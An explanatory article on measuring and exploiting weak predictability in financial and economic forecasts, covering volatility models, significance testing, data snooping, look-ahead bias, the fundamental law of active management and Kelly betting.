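Here h is the forecast variance of the day's return, r is the return, and ω, a and b are constants. For a typical share index with a daily standard deviation of 1%, a might be 0.07, b 0.92 and ω 0.01. After a normal period, a one-day fall of 5% raises the forecast variance from 1 to 0.01 + 0.07 × 25 + 0.92 × 1 = 2.68, so the forecast standard deviation for the next day is 1.6%. A 5% rise has the same effect. If no surprises follow, the extra variance shrinks by 1% a day and takes about 69 trading days to halve.

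For years GARCH models seemed to forecast volatility badly. Torben Andersen and Bollerslev explained why in *Answering the Skeptics* (1998). They first compared GARCH forecasts with squared daily returns and found an R² below 5% for both the mark and the yen against the dollar. But a squared daily return is a very poor measure of that day's volatility, because a currency can swing widely and still end the day where it began. When they instead measured volatility by adding up squared five-minute returns over the day, the R² for the same forecasts rose to almost 50% for the mark and about 40% for the yen.

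The volatility forecasts were good, and most of their apparent error came from judging them against squared returns, which measure volatility poorly. If returns are normally distributed with a variance that changes over time, even a forecaster who knew each day's true variance would have an R² of less than one third for squared returns.

Measurement error can't explain why return forecasts have an R² near zero, because investors know a month's return almost exactly.

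### Electricity prices

Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, forecast daily changes in Singapore's wholesale electricity price from 619 variables, including local supply and demand, economic statistics and global conditions. The best single models, most of them based on decision trees, had an out-of-sample R² of about 44% against a forecast of no change, and about 28–29% against a benchmark that uses only the previous value of the series.

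The 44% is less surprising than it looks, because changes in a price can be predictable even when the price itself is random. Consider a price that varies randomly around a fixed average, independently from day to day. Always forecasting a return to the average would explain 50% of the variance of its daily changes. Real electricity prices have no fixed average because they also follow the cost of gas, but their spikes do tend to fade. Consistent with this explanation, the previous price was the most important single variable in Cai and colleagues' models. The improvement over the simple benchmark is therefore the better measure of what the other variables add, and it is still far larger than anything in share or currency markets.

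Such patterns survive because electricity is expensive to store. If everyone expects wheat to cost 20% more next month, merchants buy it now and store it to sell later. This raises today's price and lowers next month's, until the expected rise barely covers storage and interest. A share costs almost nothing to store, so traders can remove even a small expected gain. An electricity supplier can't cheaply store power bought on a quiet Sunday to sell on a busy Monday, so the price can rise every Monday even though everyone knows it will.

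Electricity is hard to store, but people can still trade contracts for future delivery. By Samuelson's proof, today's price for a contract on Monday's electricity should already include the expected rise. Cai and colleagues calculate that their best forecasts would be worth as much to an investor as a riskless return of 77%. But this treats changes in the electricity price as returns an investor could earn by holding electricity, which nobody can hold like a share. The forecasts could still be valuable to a factory that can choose when to run its machines.

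### Single shares and the whole market

Shares are easy to store and trade, but Samuelson thought competition priced single companies more accurately than the market as a whole. He saw "considerable micro efficiency" alongside "considerable macro inefficiency", meaning long waves in which whole indexes drift above or below fair value.

If one bank's shares look too cheap, a trader can buy them and sell a similar bank's shares, and so lose little if the whole market crashes. The whole market has no close substitute, and the trader may have to wait years for its price to correct. News about single companies also largely averages out in an index, while a pricing error that affects all shares does not. If Samuelson was right, index returns should be more predictable than those of single shares.

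Stalla-Bourdillon (2022), in *Stock Return Predictability*, a Banque de France working paper, tested Samuelson's view that the stock market as a whole is more predictable than its parts. Using monthly US returns from 1945 to 2020, he compared the market with the 25 Fama-French portfolios, which group shares by company size and valuation. For each, he repeatedly chose whichever of 23 forecasting models had recently done best and measured that model's R² over the previous 36 months against the historical average. He rejected Samuelson's view because the portfolios were sometimes more predictable than the market and sometimes less.

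This is weak evidence against Samuelson. The average R² was negative for the market and for every portfolio, so the test mostly compares failed forecasts with each other. A portfolio of many companies also averages out much of the company news that his argument depends on. Stalla-Bourdillon repeated the test with 110 individual companies and got similar results, but only from 1986 onwards. Monthly forecasts are also a poor way to find errors that last for years, as Summers's calculations showed.

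Jeeman Jung and Robert Shiller tested the idea more directly in *Samuelson's Dictum and the Stock Market* (2005). If prices are sensible, a share that is expensive relative to its dividends should later have faster dividend growth. Jung and Shiller found this pattern across 49 US companies with records back to 1926, but not for the companies as a group. The result supports Samuelson, though the sample is small and includes only companies that survived. Lo and MacKinlay's findings also fit his view, since weekly returns showed a strong pattern in indexes and almost none in single shares.

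### Why some patterns survive

The scores below don't form a strict ranking because they use different benchmarks, but the differences between them are too large for the choice of benchmark to matter much. The inflation and output figures come from the simple models above.

| Target | Benchmark | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly change in eight exchange rates (Kilic, 60-month window) | No change | −1.4% to 1.5% |
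| US inflation next quarter, 1984–2004 | Average of the last four quarters | 4% |
| US output growth next quarter | Average growth | 12% |
| US output growth two quarters ahead | Average growth | 1.5% |
| Daily volatility of the mark and the yen | Average volatility | 40–50% |
| Daily change in Singapore's electricity price (Cai and colleagues) | No change | 44% |

Much of the difference depends on whether people can profit from a forecast and whether doing so removes the pattern. Traders who expect the yen to rise buy it, which makes it rise immediately. If they expect turbulence, they can buy options that pay off after large moves, which raises the price of options but doesn't prevent the turbulence. Nobody can buy inflation or output directly, although a central bank that acts on a forecast can also remove the pattern.

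The other main factor is how slowly the underlying causes change. Traders can't remove a pattern in output growth by exploiting it, yet growth is hard to forecast even six months ahead because most of the shocks that drive it are new each quarter. Volatility is predictable because whatever makes investors nervous usually lasts for weeks or months. Even when causes change slowly, a complicated model may not help. When the trend in inflation barely moved, a simple average captured almost all of the predictable signal.

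If this account is right, cheaper batteries should make electricity prices less predictable. Battery owners can already buy power when it is cheap and sell it a few hours later at a higher price, which narrows the gap between the two prices. Weekly and seasonal patterns should last longer, because storing power for days or months costs much more.

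## Telling a weak signal from luck

Random forecasts sometimes score well. When a signal explains only 1% of the variance, a skilled forecaster and a lucky one can have equally good records for decades.

### How many forecasts it takes

If forecasts have no connection to outcomes, the correlation measured over n independent forecasts has a standard error of about 1/√n. Researchers usually want an estimate at least two standard errors from zero, which luck alone produces about 5% of the time. A perfect forecaster's correlation is the square root of the population R², and it equals two standard errors when

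n = 4/R²

With a monthly R² of 0.5%, a forecaster needs 800 months of data, or 67 years, for an even chance of passing the significance test. The chance is only even because the measured correlation is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance requires about 7.8/R² months, or more than 1,500. Summers's slow pricing errors are an extreme case, taking thousands of years to detect from past returns.

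Directional accuracy over n independent forecasts has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A forecaster who is right 52% of the time therefore needs 2,500 forecasts to be two standard errors above the 50% expected from chance. That takes about ten years with one forecast per trading day, or about 200 years with one per month.

The table assumes that signal and noise follow bell curves and that rises and falls are equally likely.

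| Population R² | Forecasts needed, using the correlation | Directional accuracy | Forecasts needed, counting only hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 52.3% | about 2,000 |
| 1% | 400 | 53.2% | about 980 |
| 2% | 200 | 54.5% | about 490 |

Counting hits takes about two and a half times as many forecasts because it ignores the size of the moves.

### Forecasts that share the same luck

These numbers apply only to independent forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts that 100 shares will rise next month, and the shares' returns have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The number of independent forecasts to which N correlated ones are equivalent is

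N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

which is 4.8 here. If the whole market happens to rise, most of the 100 forecasts will be right together. Predicting which shares will do better than others removes much of this shared luck.

Long horizons cause a similar problem. Fifty years of data contain only ten separate five-year returns. Measuring a new five-year return every month gives about 540, but consecutive returns share 59 of their 60 months. If the predictor also changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.99 from one month to the next, the 540 returns provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

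*New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions* corrects the ordinary t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) by dividing it by the square root of the horizon. For five-year returns measured monthly, the horizon is 60 months, so a t-statistic of 10 becomes 10/√60, or about 1.3.

Results for different horizons are not independent evidence either. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, calculate that for a predictor as slow-moving as the dividend yield, the one- and two-year estimates are 99% correlated, and the one- and five-year estimates 94%. Even without any signal, the slope and the R² tend to grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. An R² that rises steadily from one year to five may therefore reflect the same chance result repeated at each horizon.

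### What counts as chance

A coin toss is the wrong comparison in a rising market because a forecaster can beat it without skill. With the index from the earlier examples, someone who always says "up" is right in 55% of months. After 400 months that record is two standard errors above 50%, although the forecasts give no information about which months will rise. Someone who says "up" in 70% of months, chosen at random, and "down" in the rest will be right 52% of the time on average.

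The Henriksson–Merton measure of market timing avoids this problem by adding together the share of rises and the share of falls that the forecaster predicted correctly. "Always up" scores 100% + 0%, and the random forecaster averages 70% + 30%. Only a forecaster with some skill can expect a total above 100%.

The baseline for chance must therefore be the score of the best naive forecast. For direction, that forecast is usually "always up". For returns, it is zero or the historical average, and for prices, it is no change.

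Many machine-learning studies of financial data compare complex models only with each other, not with a forecast of no change. Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, tested eight methods against this forecast, including standard statistical models, decision trees and several neural networks. On two popular datasets of exchange rates and share prices, no method consistently beat it. On macroeconomic price indices, many of the same methods were significantly better than the no-change forecast, so poor programming is unlikely to explain their failure on shares and currencies. Machine-learning models also lost more accuracy than statistical ones on the volatile series, as one would expect if they fitted more of the noise.

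A larger comparison gave similar results. The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) tests about a dozen methods on 25 financial datasets. For asset returns, the median out-of-sample R² against the historical average was between −2.5% and −3.8% for all three families of methods. For basis spreads, which are gaps between the prices of nearly equivalent assets, the median was 57–62%. Part of that success is probably due to an easy benchmark, since a slowly changing spread is often far from its historical average.

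The office concludes that no family improves on the average for returns, but in its own figures all three had slightly smaller average absolute errors than the benchmark. Both can be true, because forecasting the median rather than the mean tends to reduce absolute errors. Each method used only past values of the series it was forecasting, so the test doesn't show whether predictors such as interest rates would help.

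### Testing a difference in errors

According to *fev-bench* (2025), most forecasting studies report a single score for each model, which leaves readers unable to tell an advance from random variation. The usual remedy is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each date, calculate

d = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

and divide the average of d by its standard error. A result above about 2 suggests that the model is more accurate. The test works for any measure of loss, not just squared errors.

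Forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors, so the standard error must include the correlations between nearby values of d. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the usual estimate of the variance is then often negative in short samples. When it is negative, the test can't be calculated.

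Even with one-step forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test has a problem when the benchmark is a special case of the model (the two are then called "nested"). For example, a regression on the dividend yield becomes the historical average if its slope is zero. If there is no signal, error in the estimated slope should make the model less accurate than the benchmark, so equal accuracy is already mild evidence of a signal.

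Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, measured how much this matters. In their simulations without a signal, a test that should have favoured the larger model 10% of the time typically did so less than 1% of the time. Their correction subtracts from the model's average squared error the average squared gap between the two forecasts:

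adjusted difference = benchmark's error − (model's error − gap)

With a little algebra, this becomes twice the average of

(outcome − benchmark forecast) × (model forecast − benchmark forecast)

The result is positive if the model tended to forecast above the benchmark when the outcome was also above it. Dividing the result by its standard error gives a t-statistic. A value above 1.282 is significant at the 10% level, and one above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. In simulations, false alarms were slightly rarer than these levels imply.

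The correction also makes weak signals easier to detect. For a perfect forecaster with a monthly R² of 1%, the Diebold–Mariano statistic takes about 1,600 months to reach 2 on average, while the Clark–West statistic takes about 400.

Clark and West applied both tests to US share returns from 1964 to 2004, with the dividend-price ratio as the predictor. With a ten-year window, the model's average squared error was 19.57, compared with 18.92 for the historical average. The adjustment almost cancelled the difference, and the t-statistic was 0.04. When they used all past data, the t-statistic rose to 1.17, still slightly too low to be significant. They also compared two models' forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2004, using a rolling window of 67 quarters. The model that included an index of economic activity was no more accurate than the simpler one, but its adjusted t-statistic was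 2.07.

That last result is evidence that the activity index contains a signal, but it does not mean that the larger model gave better forecasts. *On Out-of-Sample Statistics for Time-Series* (Gingras, Bengio and Nadeau, 2002) distinguishes whether a relationship exists from whether it improves forecasts, and finds that tests of the two give very different results for returns on a Canadian share index. A researcher who wants to know whether a relationship exists should use the Clark–West test, but an investor choosing between two forecasts needs the unadjusted errors, because estimation error also loses the investor money.

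### Predictors that change slowly

The dividend yield causes another kind of false signal, which Stambaugh, in *Predictive Regressions*, analysed mathematically. Let x be the logarithm of the yield:

next month's return = α + βx + u

next month's x = μ + ρx + v

An unexpected rise in share prices makes u positive and v negative, because the price is part of the yield. A regression then tends to produce a positive estimate of β even when the true value is zero.

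The reason is hindsight. A researcher looking back over 50 years counts a yield as high if it was above the average for the whole period, including later years. A yield that kept rising would have raised that average and might not look high. The yields that do look high therefore tend to be those that later fell, and yields fall mostly because prices rise. *Predictable Stock Returns* describes the result as an illusion that investors can buy low and sell high.

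With T months of data, the average error in the estimated slope is approximately

bias = −((1 + 3ρ)/T) × Cov(u, v)/Var(v)

*Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) gives these values for US shares from 1947 to 2009: T is 732, ρ is 0.9996, the covariance is −0.00178 and the standard deviation of v is 0.043. The bias is therefore about 0.0053. Even if the yield had no effect, doubling it would seem to raise the next month's return by about 0.36%, which is most of the average monthly return in the earlier examples.

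They also derived the bias for longer horizons. For overlapping five-year returns it is about 0.31 on the same figures, so the bias alone would make a doubling of the yield seem to add more than 20 percentage points to the five-year return. Overlapping returns have a larger bias than separate ones, although they use more data. After correcting for the bias, Boudoukh and his coauthors found that most of the evidence for long-horizon predictability from valuation ratios disappeared.

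Ordinary significance tests also find signals far too often with such predictors. Gungor and Luger (2017), in *Small-Sample Tests for Stock Return Predictability with Possibly Non-Stationary Regressors*, built a test from the signs and ranks of returns, which needs no assumption about how the predictors move. They applied it to six popular predictors of US share returns from 1948 to 2014. The standard test strongly rejected the idea that returns were unpredictable. Their own test also rejected it, but only because of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates; none of the other five predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, had significant predictive power.

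The evidence was much weaker within periods of 10 or 20 years, and switching between monthly and quarterly data made little difference. Gungor and Luger infer that the number of years covered matters more than the number of observations.

### The best of many attempts

All the thresholds so far assume that the researcher tested one method. Data snooping means trying many methods on the same data and reporting the one that looks best. The table shows what happens when the strategies are independent and have no skill.

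| Strategies tried | Expected t-statistic of the best | Chance that at least one exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

Data snooping can happen even when every researcher is honest. If 100 people each test one idea and only the successful ones publish, readers see the same results as if one person had tested all 100 ideas and reported only the successes.

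Cooper and Gulen (2006), in *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, measured how much freedom this gives researchers. They took the data from three earlier studies of share returns and tried every combination of predictors with three or four lengths of fitting window. They ran each combination as a rolling test of a strategy that held shares when the forecast excess return was positive and government bills otherwise. The table shows what one dollar would have become, and the figures in brackets show the result of holding shares throughout.

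| Data | Combinations | Share that were significant | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, quarterly, 1973–1998 | 508 | 8–22% | $40.03 ($18.99) | $5.68 ($18.99) |
| S&P 500, monthly, 1964–1992 | 1,533 | 53–78% | $84.25 ($17.55) | $5.58 ($17.55) |
| 13 countries, monthly, to 1995 | 39,897 | 1–5% | Italy, $9.32 ($2.01) | Australia, $0.85 ($3.75) |

The ranges in the third column come from four measures of performance. For the international data, no more than 5% of the results were significant, which is the share that luck would produce.

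Small changes to the model had large effects on final wealth. In the monthly S&P 500 data, fitting the best model to the last five years instead of all past years cut its final wealth from $84.25 to $22.02. In the quarterly data, adding the dividend yield to the best model's two predictors reduced final wealth from $40.03 to between $13.81 and $28.55, depending on the length of the fitting window. No set of predictors or window length was consistently best, so the results gave little guidance on which to choose.

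Cooper and Gulen then replaced the real predictors with random numbers and repeated the search. In the quarterly data, the best random model after one search performed 56–93% as well as the best real one, depending on the measure. After ten searches, it equalled or beat the real one on every measure. The real predictors did better in the monthly S&P 500 data, where the best random model reached only 65–96% after 15 searches.

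As they acknowledge, this shows only that luck could explain the results. They therefore tested an investor who did not know which combination would turn out best and each period picked the one that had earned the most so far. In this test, two of the three datasets showed no predictability. In the monthly S&P 500 data, the investor beat the index by 0.15% a month before costs, but a trading cost of 0.1% removed the advantage in Sharpe ratio. The test is somewhat harsh, because picking the past winner from hundreds of combinations is a form of overfitting. A cautious investor might have averaged the forecasts or shrunk the coefficients instead.

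Halbert White proposed a formal correction in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000). It works as follows:

1. Calculate how much each strategy beat the benchmark on average, and note the best result.
2. Draw blocks of dates at random to make an artificial history of the same length, using the same dates for every strategy.
3. Subtract each strategy's actual average gain, so that none has a real advantage, and record the best result in this history.
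4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best result is at least as good as the real one.

Because all strategies share the same dates, the reality check accounts for similarities among them, so a hundred nearly identical trading rules raise the threshold for significance little more than one would. According to Cooper and Gulen, studies using the check found that earlier research had overstated the profits from chart patterns and calendar effects. However, the check covers only the strategies a researcher includes, and nobody has a complete list of those that others tried and abandoned.

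Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu tried to estimate the size of that search in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016). They counted 316 published factors that were supposed to explain differences between the returns on shares, and argued that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3 instead of 2. The simplest correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, gives a threshold of 3.8 for 316 factors. Higher thresholds also reject more real signals. At a t-statistic of 3, the rule for sample size becomes 9/R², so a signal with a monthly R² of 0.5% would need 150 years of data to have an even chance of passing.

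David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) compares the Sharpe ratio of the best of N trading strategies with what the luckiest of N worthless ones would achieve. Suppose a fund tests 100 independent strategies on ten years of monthly returns, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0.

1. Dividing by √12 gives a monthly ratio of 0.289.
2. For a strategy without skill, the standard error of the monthly ratio is about 1/√120, or 0.091.
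3. The best of 100 such strategies should be about 2.53 standard errors above zero (the paper's formula gives a slightly higher figure than the exact 2.51). This is a monthly ratio of 0.231, or 0.8 a year.
4. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund's strategy is (0.289 − 0.231) × √119 / 1.02 = 0.62 standard errors above that level.
5. This corresponds to a confidence of 73%.

Without the adjustment, the confidence would have been 99.9%. To reach 95% after testing 100 strategies, the best would need an annual ratio of about 1.3. The full formula lowers the confidence further if returns include occasional large losses, which a short record may not show. It raises the confidence if the 100 strategies are similar, since they then count as fewer independent attempts.

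### Information from the future

Leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the data used to forecast it, is more dangerous than luck because more data make the false signal look more certain. Look-ahead bias is its most common form in finance. Suppose a model is meant to forecast each month's return from the last daily return before the month begins, but a dating error gives it the return from the month's first day instead. If a month has 21 trading days and daily returns are independent, that day accounts for 1/21 of the monthly variance. The model will have an R² of nearly 5%, about ten times that of a plausible signal, and will usually pass a significance test within seven or eight years of data.

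The way researchers divide their data can have the same effect. In ordinary cross-validation, they split the data into several parts and test the model on each part after fitting it to all the others, including later ones. Gingras and his coauthors warn that this can give optimistic results for time series, and recommend fitting only to earlier data at each step. Even then, overlapping returns can leak information from the test data into the fitting data. The 12-month returns that start in January and February share 11 months, so if one is a test case, the other must not be in the fitting data. Leaving a gap as long as the forecast horizon between the fitting and test data prevents this.

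Other leaks come from the data. Statistical offices revise output figures for years, so today's figure for a past quarter may differ from the one that investors saw. A list of today's large companies leaves out those that failed. Guo's forecasts lost nearly all of their 11.9% R² when he calculated one ratio without later data. A language model's training data may include text about the outcome it is used to forecast.

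A researcher's own knowledge can also leak into a test. Cooper and Gulen point out that testing a sophisticated search algorithm on data from decades before anyone had the computers to run it gives a false impression of what investors could have earned. They also found that the model that best fit the whole monthly S&P 500 sample ranked second of 1,533 in a supposedly out-of-sample test on the same years, in which each forecast used all earlier data. Choosing predictors because earlier studies found them successful has a similar effect.

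Running the whole procedure on simulated, unpredictable returns can expose some of these mistakes, because any score reliably better than the benchmark must come from the procedure. This test cannot remove the influence of what the researcher already knows about history. Fixing the model first and then testing it on new data does remove it, but collecting enough data to test one monthly forecast with an R² of 0.5% would take about 67 years.

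## How small an edge is still useful

A model can find a real signal and predict better than chance, yet still make no money. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets will come out ahead if they bet often enough, but traders pay for each trade, some price moves are much larger than others, and the price already reflects what other people expect.

### Directional accuracy and R²

Many forecasters report that they get the direction of returns right 55% of the time, yet their R² is close to zero or negative. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows that these results are compatible:

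1. Suppose a forecaster gets the direction right with probability p, and the expected size of the move, up or down, is m.
2. The expected return in the predicted direction is p × m − (1 − p) × m, or (2p − 1)m. This is the forecast that minimizes squared errors. If p is 55% and m is 0.7%, it is only 0.07%.
3. For the best possible forecast, the R² against a forecast of no change is the average squared forecast divided by the average squared return.
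4. Substituting the forecast from step 2 gives

R² = κ(2p − 1)²

Here κ is the average of m² divided by the average squared return. It is about 0.64 if returns follow a bell curve with constant volatility, and lower if they include more extreme days. Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones.

| Directional accuracy | R² for the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02% |
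| 52% | 0.09% |
| 55% | 0.55% |
| 60% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 55% |

Even a forecaster who predicted the direction of every day's move correctly would explain only 55% of the variance, because the size of each move would still be uncertain.

Zhang assumes that the chance of being right is the same every day, whatever the size of the move. Volatility may be predictable, but Zhang also assumes that the expected size of the move relative to that volatility is constant.

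The first assumption matters a great deal. If signal and noise both follow bell curves, as in the earlier table of how many forecasts it takes to detect a signal, an accuracy of 55% corresponds to an R² of about 2.5%, more than four times Zhang's figure. In that case the forecaster is right more often when the signal is strong, and also when the move is large. (If a bell curve is centred slightly above zero, small rises and falls are almost equally likely, but a large rise is noticeably more likely than an equally large fall.)

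*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (Brou and Luger, 2026) provides some evidence against the assumption. Brou and Luger let the chance of a rise depend on the size of the move, and they forecast monthly US share returns substantially better than linear regressions did. Zhang's formula therefore fits a forecaster who is equally confident every day. A forecaster whose confidence varies may have a higher R² for the same accuracy.

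The measured R² can be negative even when p is above 50%, either because the forecasts are too large or because the correct calls happen to fall on quiet days. If the forecaster in the example predicts a full move of 0.7% each day instead of 0.07%, the directional accuracy is still 55%, but the R² falls to −44%. With forecasts that large, the R² would be negative at any accuracy below 75%. Even perfectly scaled forecasts with an expected R² of 0.55% would have a negative R² by chance in more than a quarter of all years.

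Zhang found negative values of both kinds in simulations based on the two indices. Because the simulated forecasts were right or wrong at random, these results confirm the algebra but don't show that real forecasts meet the assumptions.

### What a small R² is worth to an investor

In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) worked out how much a forecast can add to an investor's return. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of holding shares and γ the investor's aversion to risk. An investor who weighs average return against variance should hold

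position = expected excess return / (γ × variance)

Without a signal, the position is constant and earns an average excess return of S²/γ. An investor who knows the signal holds more shares when the expected return is high, which raises the average to (S² + R²)/(γ(1 − R²)). Dividing the second figure by the first and subtracting 1 gives

proportional gain = (R²/(1 − R²)) × ((1 + S²)/S²)

When the monthly Sharpe ratio S is 0.11, using a signal with an R² of 0.5% raises an investor's average excess return by about 42%. For an investor with a risk aversion of 3, that is an increase from 4.8% to 6.9% a year. When R² and S² are small, the proportional gain is roughly R²/S², so an R² of 0.5% produces a large gain because S² is only 1.2%.

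Part of the gain comes from taking more risk. If the investor scaled both strategies to the same risk, the forecast would raise the average return by about 18%.

The formula also assumes that the investor knows the signal exactly and can borrow or sell short without limit. With a monthly standard deviation of 4%, this investor would sell shares short in about 6% of months and hold more than 150% of their wealth in shares in another 16%. When Campbell and Thompson ruled out such positions, their forecasts were commonly worth about 0.5% a year, before trading costs.

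An R² must be compared with the S² for the same period. The daily S² is only about 0.06%, so by this formula a daily R² of 0.55% would raise the expected return more than tenfold. Campbell and Thompson warn that regressions with a high R² would be "too profitable to believe". A claim of 55% accuracy on the daily direction of a major index deserves the same suspicion, unless trading costs would wipe out the profit.

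### Many small bets

A forecaster with a tiny edge can make up for it by using the edge often. In 1989 Richard Grinold described this in what he called the fundamental law of active management. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, derive it from the best choice of positions. In the simplest case the outcomes are uncorrelated:

1. The forecast for each bet is IC × σ × z. IC is the information coefficient, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and z is the strength of the forecast, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
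2. The best position is proportional to the forecast divided by σ².
3. Leaving out a constant that later cancels, each bet then adds an average of IC² to the profit and IC² to its variance.
4. After N bets the expected profit is N × IC² and its standard deviation is √N × IC. Dividing one by the other gives

information ratio = IC × √N

A fund that makes ten independent bets on each of 250 trading days makes 2,500 a year. With an information coefficient of 0.02, its annual information ratio is 0.02 × √2,500 = 1, enough for the fund to beat its benchmark in about 84% of years. Yet each forecast explains only 0.04% of the variance and gets the direction right about 50.6% of the time.

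Real bets are rarely independent. If the profits on each day's ten bets have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the ten bets count as only 3.6 independent ones. The fund then makes the equivalent of about 890 independent bets a year, and its information ratio falls to 0.6.

Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, says that many investors wrongly use the number of shares they hold as N, the number of independent bets. He describes a formula by David Buckle that accounts for correlations among both forecasts and returns. For two shares whose returns have a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.3 independent bets if the forecasts always agree, but 2.7 if the forecasts are unrelated. The second figure is above two because a trader who expects one share to beat the other can buy it and sell the other, which cancels much of their shared risk.

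Skill also varies over time. Menchero cites a result by Zhuanxin Ding and Douglas Martin that the information ratio cannot exceed the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a fund forecasts the returns of 2,000 shares each month, and its information coefficient averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Grinold's law would give an annual information ratio of 3.1 if the shares were independent. Ding and Martin's formula gives 1.3, and adding shares could not raise it above 1.4.

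A common defence of Grinold's law is that a casino makes money from a small edge over many roulette spins. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Estimation Error and the "Fundamental Law of Active Management"*, reply that a casino knows its edge, which is always positive, whereas an investor's edge is uncertain and may be negative. They also doubt that an analyst who suddenly has to cover twice as many companies can forecast each one as well as before. By Grinold's formula, a 29% drop in the information coefficient would cancel the benefit of doubling the number of bets.

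Trading restrictions reduce the ratio further. Clarke and his coauthors multiply it by a transfer coefficient, which measures how closely a fund's actual positions match the ones its forecasts imply. A fund that cannot sell short, for example, can do little with a forecast that a small company's shares will fall. If the transfer coefficient is 0.5, the information ratio in the example drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and the fund beats its benchmark in only 62% of years.

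But removing every restriction can also backfire. In *Lost in Translation*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024) controlled the accuracy of their forecasts by mixing past averages with up to 10% of the actual future return. The Sharpe ratio rose with accuracy when they used the forecasts to time the whole US market. But when they fed forecasts for industry portfolios into a standard optimizer, it rose at first and then fell or fluctuated, because more varied forecasts led to extreme positions.

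### How much to bet

Suppose a gambler has a 52% chance of winning an even-money bet and can repeat it indefinitely. Betting everything each time would soon lead to ruin. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler bets a fraction f of current wealth and wins with probability p, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

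g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 2p − 1, so the best stake is 4% of wealth. Growth is then about (2p − 1)²/2, or 0.08% per bet. This growth rate, like Zhang's R², depends on the square of the edge.

| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical wealth after 1,000 bets, starting with $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.06% | $182 |
| 4% | 0.08% | $223 |
| 8% | about 0% | about $100 |
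| 10% | −0.10% | $36 |

A gambler who bets too much or overestimates the edge can lose money on favourable bets. If the true chance of winning is 51%, a 4% stake produces no growth. Since nobody can measure a small edge in returns precisely, it is sensible to bet less than Kelly's formula recommends. Half the recommended stake still gives three quarters of the growth. Even with the right stake, about a quarter of gamblers would be behind after 1,000 bets.

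### The break-even hit rate

Suppose a trader bets on the direction of an index, the typical move is m, and buying and later selling costs c. A correct forecast earns m − c and a wrong one loses m + c. If the trader is right with probability p, the expected profit is (2p − 1)m − c, which is positive only if

p > 1/2 + c/(2m)

The table assumes that an index's moves have a standard deviation of 4% over one month, and that this grows with the square root of time. It ignores the index's average rise.

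| Holding period | Typical move | Break-even accuracy, cost 0.05% | Break-even accuracy, cost 0.20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.14% | 68% | impossible |
| One day | 0.70% | 53.6% | 64% |
| One month | 3.2% | 50.8% | 53% |

Trading more often increases the number of bets in Grinold's law, but each bet earns less and costs about the same. In the example with 2,500 bets, if the shares have a daily standard deviation of 2%, the average profit is about 0.05% of the money traded. A cost of 0.05% per trade would wipe out this profit and reduce the information ratio from 1 to zero.

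Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, simulated daily forecasts of corn and soybean futures with different levels of accuracy. They used actual prices from 1988 and assumed a cost of $50 for buying and selling a contract. For a trader who was nearly indifferent to risk, a year of forecasts that were right 55% of the time was worth about −$1,700 for corn but $6,400 for soybeans. Corn trading broke even at about 57% accuracy, and soybean trading at about 52.5%. Soybeans required less accuracy because the value of a soybean contract moved much more in dollars, while the trading cost was the same.

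A strategy can remain profitable after costs if trading is cheap and the forecasts are good enough. In *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), a portfolio of the shares with the highest forecast returns earned an average of 0.104% a day before costs. Replacing about a third of the holdings each day, at a cost of 0.0624% of the amount replaced, reduced that return by about a fifth, to 0.0835%.

Other models make no money even before costs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, ranked 2,000 Tokyo shares each day with 11 versions of their model and of simpler alternatives. Over 500 test days, ten of the 11 failed to make money even with free trading. They also cite a study by Rajveer Pall in which a model predicted direction correctly 73.3% of the time but made 471 trades a year and lost money after costs. By the formula above, a loss at that accuracy would require costs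 of almost half the typical move, or larger losses on wrong forecasts than gains on right ones.

Investors can reduce trading costs by trading less. Under the trading rule in *Towards Financial World Modeling* (2026), an investor buys or sells a share only if the expected gain exceeds the combined cost of buying and selling it. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) proves that, because of trading costs, the most useful forecast need not have the smallest squared error. An investor gains little from predicting short-lived moves that are too expensive to trade.

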